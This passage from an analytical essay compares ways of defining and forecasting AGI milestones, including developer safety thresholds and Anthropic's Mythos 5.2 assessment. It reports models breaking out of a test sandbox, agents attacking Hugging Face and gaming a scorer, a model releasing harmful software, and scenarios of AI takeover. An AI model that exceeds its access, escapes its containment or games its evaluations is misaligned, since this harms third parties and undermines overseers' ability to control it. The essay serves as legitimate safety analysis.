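| Task share | When will AI beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks? | Forecasting Research Institute | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Task share | When will AI match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks? | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Economic or social effect | How important will AI be by 2040? | Forecasting Research Institute | 35% for agriculture's level or higher |
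| Economic or social effect | What share of new hires at 15 top technology companies will have a year's experience or less? | Forecasting Research Institute | Close to its current low |
| Economic or social effect | How much cybercrime loss will people report to the FBI in 2031? | Forecasting Research Institute | $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |
| Benchmark score | When will one AI system pass a set of tests of general ability? | Metaculus | September 2032 |
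| Benchmark score | When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take experts eight hours? | Forecasting Research Institute | 2030 |
| Benchmark score | How long a task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | Forecasting Research Institute | 3.4 hours |
| Unsupervised work | When would a company rather lose its engineers than its coding AI? | AI Futures Project | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
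| Unsupervised work | When will AI alone be worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI? | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 |
| Observed goals or misbehavior | Will METR or a similar group find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | Forecasting Research Institute | Open until 2030 |
| Strategic awareness | None | – | – |
| Harm or politics | Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050? | Forecasting Research Institute | 62% |
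| Harm or politics | Will an AI-related catastrophe kill over 10% of people within five years, by 2100? | Forecasting Research Institute | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Harm or politics | Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI's initial release on safety grounds by 2030? | Forecasting Research Institute | 50% |
| Harm or politics | Will two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040? | Forecasting Research Institute | About 25% if AI progress is rapid |

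Forecasts not attributed to a named group are medians or averages for LEAP's experts. Some already look dated. While the panel was still answering, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly as long as the experts expected by the end of the year.

Forecasters track autonomy, at least in AI research. The AI Futures Project's milestones come close to measuring how well a company could manage without its people. The fifteen questions in the sample cover goals much less. The only one on misbehavior is about whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and an AI that can do this may not want to. None of the questions is about whether AI uses an understanding of power in its plans.

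Questions about harm don't fill the gap either. Panelists most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which can happen through faulty software, or from cyberattacks, which a criminal with a good tool can carry out. LEAP's catastrophe question compares a world where AI remains a capable assistant with one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These worlds are defined by AI's level of capability, and panelists had to decide for themselves what goals the AI in each would have.

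A wider search would find some exceptions. The 2023 survey of researchers added questions about what future AI systems would be like. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, once put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, on the condition that no catastrophe came before APS systems existed. So forecasters can use Carlsmith's concept of APS systems, even though it doesn't appear in the best-known questions.

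### Why questions about tasks are easier to ask

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets need events everyone can observe, because they have to pay the people who were right. A score or a dollar amount works well. Even events that seem simple need careful wording. In June 2026, two days after LEAP's panelists finished answering, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This looked like the restriction the panelists had just been forecasting, but it didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

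Forecasters can use public data, such as METR's time horizons and the FBI's cybercrime totals. But evidence about a model's goals often comes from experiments inside AI companies, sometimes on models that nobody else can use. If no company reports a problem, forecasters can't tell whether the models behaved well or nobody checked.

Forecasters also learn about their mistakes from regular results. According to the AI Futures Project, people who predicted 2025's AI progress were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Experts have made worse errors over longer periods. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, and it solved one in 2026. Nobody has comparable records of how predictions about AI's goals turned out.

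People also need to agree on terms. Most readers have a rough idea of what it means for AI to do an accountant's job, but philosophers disagree about what it means for AI to have a goal.

These reasons explain why forecasters use benchmarks better than they explain why forecasters use task shares. If clear resolution were essential, forecasters would avoid "90% of non-physical tasks", which nobody has a practical way to measure. LEAP solved this problem with a vote, and it could do the same for a question about lasting goals. The main advantages of task shares are that they sound concrete and have been in use for years, so new forecasts are easy to compare with old ones.

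Questions about misbehavior can also have workable criteria. For example, forecasters could ask whether a model will deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. They could count only cases where a public report by the developer or an outside evaluator explicitly concludes that the model deliberately performed below its ability, and exclude cases where someone had told it to. The answer would still depend on the evaluator's judgment, but LEAP's AGI question also depends on judgment, in its case that of a panel.

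A harder obstacle is that the most useful questions are often conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI automates all remote work. Alexander notes that markets have been slow to offer such questions, partly because they must refund everyone when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions, can answer any number of conditional ones. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

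### The same date and a tenfold difference in risk

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect AI to be able to do all remote work in 2035. They also agree about the danger of each kind of AI. If the work is done by agents with lasting goals of their own and a good understanding of power, they think the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 30%. If it is done by services that drop each task when it ends, they think the chance is 0.5%. They disagree only about q, the chance that the AI will be of the more dangerous kind. Ana says 5% and Ben says 66%. For each of them,

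risk = q × 30% + (1 − q) × 0.5%,

which comes to 2% for Ana and 20% for Ben. A survey that asked only for the date would record them as having the same view.

Suppose a forecasting site then asks: "By the end of 2030, will an independent evaluator report that a widely used AI agent pursued, across several unrelated assignments, an aim nobody had given it, and tried to stop people from removing that aim?" Ana and Ben agree that the chance of such a report is 80% if AI is heading toward the dangerous kind and 4% if it isn't, in which case the report would be a false alarm.

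| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Date for full remote-work automation | 2035 | 2035 |
| Chance that the AI will be of the dangerous kind | 5% | 66% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of the evaluator's report by 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the report appears | 16% | 29% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.8% | 9% |

Their answers of 8% and 54% show the disagreement immediately. If the report appears, Bayes' rule raises q to 51% for Ana and 97% for Ben, and their estimates of the risk then differ by less than a factor of two. If no report appears, both estimates fall, but Ben's is still eleven times Ana's, and he can reasonably think that the evaluators missed something.

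Real forecasters have disagreed by far more than this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, eleven people skeptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it spent eight weeks on the subject. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. Yet by the end of the project, the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%, about 170 times as high.

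According to the Forecasting Research Institute, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities explained little of the disagreement. One of the short-term questions that best explained it was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said real demonstrations would shift their views more than theory would, and the concerned group said it would worry less if years of progress passed without any such demonstrations.

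Even so, participants expected the answer to one of these top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Besides goals, the groups disagreed about how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would be far more capable than people at everything relevant. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

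## What thresholds do AI developers use to trigger safety measures?

AI developers have to decide how to handle the models they train even while forecasters disagree about AI's goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links dangerous abilities to safety measures. All three frameworks include thresholds for automating AI research. They differ more in how they treat autonomy, goals and stealth, and are often less definite about what the developer will do in those areas.

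### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) has a threshold for automated research and development (R&D) that AI can cross in two ways. The first is if models can "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost. This resembles Cotra's milestone for the full automation of AI research.

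The second is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each used to bring a threefold gain per year, the combined gain was ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

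Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough to cross this part of the threshold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. It also wouldn't be enough for AI to keep progress steady while other sources of progress ran out. Anthropic added this clarification in July because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company whose other sources of progress had run out might depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing this part of the threshold.

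OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical level for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI makes each new generation of models arrive five times as fast for several months.

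*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, argues that the fivefold test comes too late. Seven months at that speed would bring almost three years of progress before OpenAI had to respond. The critique proposes halting development when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. If current models are at about a working week and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that is roughly 11 months away. A superhuman researcher would also meet OpenAI's threshold and could arrive earlier, but the company would have to recognize it without an agreed test.

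The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly had one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

### Why AI research gets its own threshold

Computer and information research scientists earn about 0.05% of US wages, so replacing all of them would barely change a measure of the share of tasks automated. Developers single out AI research because automating it could affect everything else. Anthropic's threshold applies in principle to other fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because current models are good at it and it is easier to assess. The company also warns that faster AI research alone could make every other threat in its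 policy develop very quickly.

Faster progress would also put pressure on safety work, because the people checking new models would have much less time to find out whether they are harmless. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its main assessment of catastrophic risks, every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month gap between reports would cover what used to be a year of progress. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, it would cover two and a half years.

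### Thresholds for what a system is like

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It concerns whether these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold therefore includes authority, the pursuit of goals and the ability to hide, which the share of tasks automated doesn't measure. A system can meet the threshold without having a lasting goal or any wish to commit sabotage.

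DeepMind's levels of "instrumental reasoning" concern situational awareness and stealth. In the 2025 version, a model reached the first level when DeepMind could no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. DeepMind suggested responding by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the second level, this monitoring would no longer be enough, and DeepMind was still researching what to do instead.

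OpenAI initially put many such properties in a category for further research. When the company revised its framework in 2025, Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would study whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown. These research categories don't have their own High and Critical levels.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, which require safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a High model widely inside the company. The stated reason is that a model able to work alone for long periods and get around monitoring could prevent OpenAI from tracking any other risk. The model's skill therefore triggers safeguards that address how it might behave.

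| Threshold | What crosses it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI can replace its researchers, or progress doubles | Stronger security, monitoring and evidence of alignment; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment | Trusted AI could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | A published account of abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
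| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | AI helps each researcher like a skilled engineer | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman researcher, or a fivefold speedup | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| DeepMind, AI research (2025) | AI speeds up progress substantially or replaces a research team | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
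| DeepMind, instrumental reasoning (2025) | Enough awareness and stealth to threaten human control | Monitoring of the model's reasoning |

The responses in Anthropic's row for automated R&D are weaker than they look. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, many of its planned measures have been public goals instead of firm commitments. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't by itself stop development. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in front, which may be true.

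OpenAI is also rewriting its whole safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical level, in cybersecurity, and would need stronger safeguards.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to say whether its models are below the research threshold. In February 2026, when the threshold was the ability to automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed that month's Risk Report and found the case inadequate. METR criticized an employee survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed out that AI could speed up research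 a great deal before automating all of it.

By August, models had started to score too close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests for the tests to measure further improvement. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company still didn't believe AI had doubled the pace of its research, but had become less confident of this.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, days after METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. It estimated the speedup at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a speedup of 2 or higher.

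The evidence on replacing researchers was more reassuring. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though it wasn't certain. But the model solved a clear majority of a set of internal research problems that represent about a month of unpublished academic work.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling from these figures. Whether that matters depends on who has the burden of proof. From October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and an estimate of 1.88 against a limit of 2 would hardly have met that standard. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential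 RSI in 2027*.

The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had determined that it *had* met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This doesn't strictly contradict the system card, since the policy applies to doublings that Anthropic observes *or expects*. But it shows that the threshold doesn't describe a single model, since Mythos 5.2 was the same system on both days and the finding changed because of models that Anthropic had not yet released.

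The benchmark evidence also has gaps. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic also removed much of METR's reasoning about AI's contribution from the public version. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

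### Measuring research skill directly

A company's rate of progress is an indirect measure of what its AI can do, because it also depends on computing power, new data and the people it hires. A more direct measure is how many research problems a model solves, which Anthropic tested with the month-long problems. Another internal test was a long task on which earlier models got between half and three quarters right. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 came close to the maximum score, so the task can hardly distinguish it from a better model.

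Solving such problems is stronger evidence of research skill than writing many lines of code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers' daily output of code had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a test of problem solving begins after somebody has chosen a problem worth studying, so a high score doesn't show that a model could replace a research team. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training by itself.

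A high score also can't show how a model would use its skill. A model that would sabotage its successor's training might solve research problems just as well as one that would help.

### When skill and behavior point in different directions

Developers try to fill that gap with separate alignment assessments, which look for behavior such as deception, sabotage and helping users cause harm. The results can differ greatly from those of research skill tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

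| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is much better at research than Mythos 5 but broke out less than a tenth as often. A threshold based only on research would have ranked Mythos 5.2 as the more worrying model, and one based only on this test would have reversed the order. Each ranking would be partly right, because Mythos 5.2 could do more damage if it tried but appears less inclined to ignore its limits.

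The word "appears" matters because Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, suspected that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. An assessment can also miss problems in a model that doesn't seem unusual. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 published harmful software to the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise.

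Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the research threshold raises the standard of evidence for alignment, and the threshold still applies if alignment results are good. Anthropic recommends that a developer that crosses it make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The developer should also consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence, because AI may by then be doing much of the safety research. This is a sensible use for a work-based threshold, which doesn't measure an AI's goals but does give the company a reason to stop trusting weak evidence about them.

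Anthropic's policy is less definite when a model behaves badly but is well below the research threshold. No rate of sandbox escapes automatically stops a release. Anthropic has to describe the problem and explain why the benefits justify the risk, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had not fully automated AI research. The company treated the attack as a reason to tighten its safeguards, citing it alongside the early evidence about Astra's hacking skills in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

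An alignment assessment that used to be adequate can also weaken as models become more capable. A developer can initially argue that a model is too limited to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on evidence that they wouldn't attempt it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at acting covertly, which weakened parts of its argument, but it judged that enough other evidence remained to call the risk low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he worries that Anthropic assesses each model by how it differs from the last one, so a series of small changes could leave the company relying on an argument that no longer holds.

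## Would milestones based on the missing properties work better?

Anthropic struggled to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, even with many benchmark scores. Deciding whether an AI has lasting goals would be even harder, which is one of the best arguments for milestones based only on tasks.

### The case for counting tasks

Task-automation definitions don't specify how developers will build AI, so people can check whether AI can prepare a tax return without deciding whether it plans. A forecaster who made planning part of a milestone in 2021 would have struggled to judge whether a system met it, because Carlsmith couldn't tell whether a system like GPT-3 planned anything when it wrote text. He was also unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft with complex, flexible strategies.

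Anyone can also check a task list against public data by downloading O\*NET and the US wage statistics, recomputing a task share and objecting to a particular row. Outsiders can rarely check evidence about a model's goals this way.

Automation forecasts are useful whatever one thinks about the risk of catastrophe. A finance ministry that expects AI to do half of all office work by 2032 has to plan for lower income tax receipts and more unemployment claims, and it doesn't need to know whether the AI understands power. People who disagree about the danger can still work on the same forecast.

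Finally, counting tasks avoids concepts that even the people who use them distrust. Carlsmith writes of "muddyness" in ideas such as planning and objectives, and expects many of them to change as people gain experience with advanced AI, so a milestone based on them might mean something different by the time anyone reached it. He uses them anyway because he thinks the argument needs them. One can describe an AI causing a catastrophe without mentioning objectives, but it is then hard to explain why anyone should expect AI to behave that way.

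This is a strong case for using task shares in research and economic planning. The case is weaker if it depends on a task-automation definition being easy to apply, because OpenAI and Microsoft tried to apply one for seven years.

### What happened when money depended on the definition

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

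OpenAI described AGI differently when it announced the partnership, as a system that masters more fields of study than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A machine could fit that description without being able to drive a truck or clean a hotel room.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

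The profit test doesn't require a system to be "highly autonomous". A chatbot with 500 million subscribers and a monthly profit of $5 on each would make $30 billion a year. It would pass $100 billion in less than three and a half years, even if it only answered questions. Agents that could run whole companies unaided might earn far less if rivals sold equally good agents at cost. Profits are easier to check than autonomy, but they depend on competition and prices as much as on what the AI can do. Checking the test isn't simple either, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have had to judge before the profits were made.

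Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could at first decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried about a premature announcement. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such announcement. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would have ended the companies' revenue sharing and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

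But the companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear on a joint podcast that they didn't share a definition of AGI. A few months earlier, according to The Decoder, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

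In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they replaced it with a calendar date and a dollar amount. Under the amended deal that OpenAI (2026) announced that April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models through 2032. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* gives the reported limit on the total.

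OpenAI and Microsoft might have dropped the clause even if its definition had been perfect. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the new negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The contract was also an unusually hard case, because each side stood to gain from a different answer about whether the definition had been met. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would argue at least as fiercely about whether an AI had lasting goals.

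Still, O\*NET and public wage data existed throughout those seven years, and the known versions of the test don't use them. Two companies with expert lawyers adopted "most economically valuable work" as a definition, then relied on profits, a panel and dates instead of working out which work it covered. Task-automation definitions aren't easy to apply, though they may well be easier than the alternatives.

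An alternative milestone should therefore meet the same standards. Reaching it should be evidence about the risk of catastrophe, outsiders should be able to observe it, and people who want different answers should be able to agree on whether it has been reached.

### APS systems as a forecasting target

The most direct alternative is to forecast APS systems, which combine skills that can confer power with planning and strategic awareness. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build before 2070. He could imagine a somewhat lower estimate, but thought one under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

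The forecasts Carlsmith listed alongside this estimate were all for other milestones, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%, two Metaculus questions, and the survey of researchers about machines that can do "every task". He had little else to consult, since hardly anyone had forecast planning or strategic awareness directly. But if forecasters relabel a date for task automation as a date for APS systems, the new milestone will add very little information.

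APS systems matter a lot to the risk of AI seeking power, but they don't make catastrophe likely by themselves. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070. Every scenario he counted requires APS systems to be feasible, which he gave a 65% chance, so his estimates imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they are (0.05 ÷ 0.65). In the remaining cases, developers don't build the systems, the systems don't seek power on a large scale, or people stop them. He raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

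The milestone is hard to observe and hard to agree on. A system can meet Carlsmith's definition even if nobody can easily tell whether it plans. In late 2026, two people could reasonably apply the definition and disagree about whether APS systems had already arrived. One could argue that they had, because AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that specialists had missed, and OpenAI's agents had spent days planning around a scorer and collecting login details. The other could reply that people still chose the research problems, so AI had not fully automated any field that gives power, and that the agents hardly considered the people who could shut them down.

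### Aguirre's three ingredients

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, keeps the term AGI but treats it as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes "full" AGI as able to do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or above expert level. It also learns efficiently and transfers what it knows to new fields.

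Aguirre ranks "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks as well as an expert but has limited autonomy, just below full AGI. He therefore uses autonomy to separate the two classes, whereas the share of tasks automated reflects autonomy only indirectly. A set of services that did nearly everything but needed clerks to direct them would not count as full AGI.

Aguirre avoids the phrase "human level" because people differ so much, and because AI can be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at something else. His own standard is so high that no single person meets it, and he compares full AGI to a large group of top experts combined into one mind.

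A definition with several conditions is met only when the last of them is. If AI became an expert hacker in 2028 but couldn't work without oversight until 2033, full AGI would arrive in 2033 at the earliest. Much of the danger could come sooner. Aguirre imagines a crime syndicate that uses full AGI to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of people at once. A syndicate could do much of this with the 2028 AI, since its members would supply the goals and the supervision.

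The definition leaves out lasting goals entirely. An AI that could run a company would need some strategic awareness, but it might run the company faithfully for its owners or secretly for itself. People could observe a system's autonomy by leaving it alone with long projects, which is an advantage over the APS milestone. But they would probably argue over "roughly all" tasks as they do over "virtually all".

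### Profiles instead of a finishing line

A different approach is to describe each system on several scales without setting a threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales that run from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is how far a system can act without outside direction.
- **Efficacy** combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Limited control over physical objects scores 3, as does moderate control that works only through what people decide to do.
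- **Goal complexity** runs from pursuing one simple goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to inventing new goals without limit.
- **Generality** runs from a single specialty to every human cognitive task.

They rated four systems, most of which are now old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
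| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings make sense only when considered separately. Their sum would be 14 for the Waymo car and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though a self-driving taxi is very unlikely to disempower humanity. The car can act on the physical world without a driver, but only by driving. If Waymo's software could also write code and negotiate contracts, its high scores for autonomy and efficacy would be more worrying.

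Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles include more of what a task share leaves out, but they have no scale for strategic awareness. Their scale for goals measures how complex a goal is, not how long it lasts. One of their examples of a complex goal is choosing the right interest rate for a national economy, which an AI adviser could drop as soon as the central bank had voted. Staying switched on is a much simpler goal, but it could last indefinitely. Only the top level of that scale, at which a system generates its own goals, comes close to what worries Carlsmith.

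Autonomy and efficacy are easier to observe, because an outsider can rate them largely from a system's tools, permissions and record. The ratings change when the system's owner changes its setup. Giving a chatbot access to other software raises its efficacy, and giving it a memory lets it pursue longer plans, even if the underlying model is the same. A profile therefore needs a date and a description of the setup.

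Raters may still disagree about scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because it acts only within a simulated game and can't change the rules. But they also say it has completely mastered that game. On their scale, comprehensive control of a simulated environment earns a 3, so another careful rater could defend that score.

### If every human died

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that is much easier to picture. An AI population is *self-sufficient* if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using whatever chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had.

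This would take a very wide range of skills. Robots would have to repair the power grid and data centers before anything important failed. At first the AI systems might make more copies of themselves by rewriting themselves to run on less hardware. Once they reached the limit of that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. Over longer periods they would need to find new raw materials and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects that this would eventually require science far beyond what people know today.

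Cotra chose such a dramatic test partly because she finds phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bloodless. People interpret them very differently without noticing. Someone who says AGI already exists may still find it absurd that AI could survive for centuries without humans, and Cotra wants a milestone that exposes such disagreements.

Self-sufficiency is also directly connected to human extinction. If AI systems killed everyone while they still needed people to run the power stations, they would soon stop working too. To keep pursuing its goals, a misaligned AI would therefore have to become self-sufficient first. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that could achieve its goals without surviving, or to a person who used AI to design a lethal virus, because neither would have a reason to wait.

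Unlike most task-automation definitions, Cotra's milestone depends on deployment. AI might be *able* to maintain power plants while people still did the work, and if those people died, the AI might not build enough robots in time to replace them. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, at most a couple of years after the necessary abilities exist. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a substantive disagreement with her about the future, which will show in their forecast of self-sufficiency.

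Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She forecasts that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI could probably keep operating and growing for centuries.

Cotra doesn't recommend waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure the systems need, or take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Self-sufficiency could therefore come well after the point of no return. She considered a more direct milestone, the time when AI systems could take over if they worked together, but found it too confusing because people don't agree on what a takeover is.

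The milestone is also about what AI *could* do. Suppose a collection of agents had every necessary skill and enough robots, but each agent stopped when it finished its assignment. If everyone died, the agents might complete their last jobs and then wait for instructions. It is unclear whether they would count as self-sufficient. If they do, self-sufficiency doesn't require lasting goals. Otherwise, judging whether AI has reached the milestone requires finding out what the agents would do with nobody left to direct them.

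### Robots, repairs and know-how

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In his debate with Cotra, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have its robots. Waymo's cars can drive themselves, but Lee expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless.

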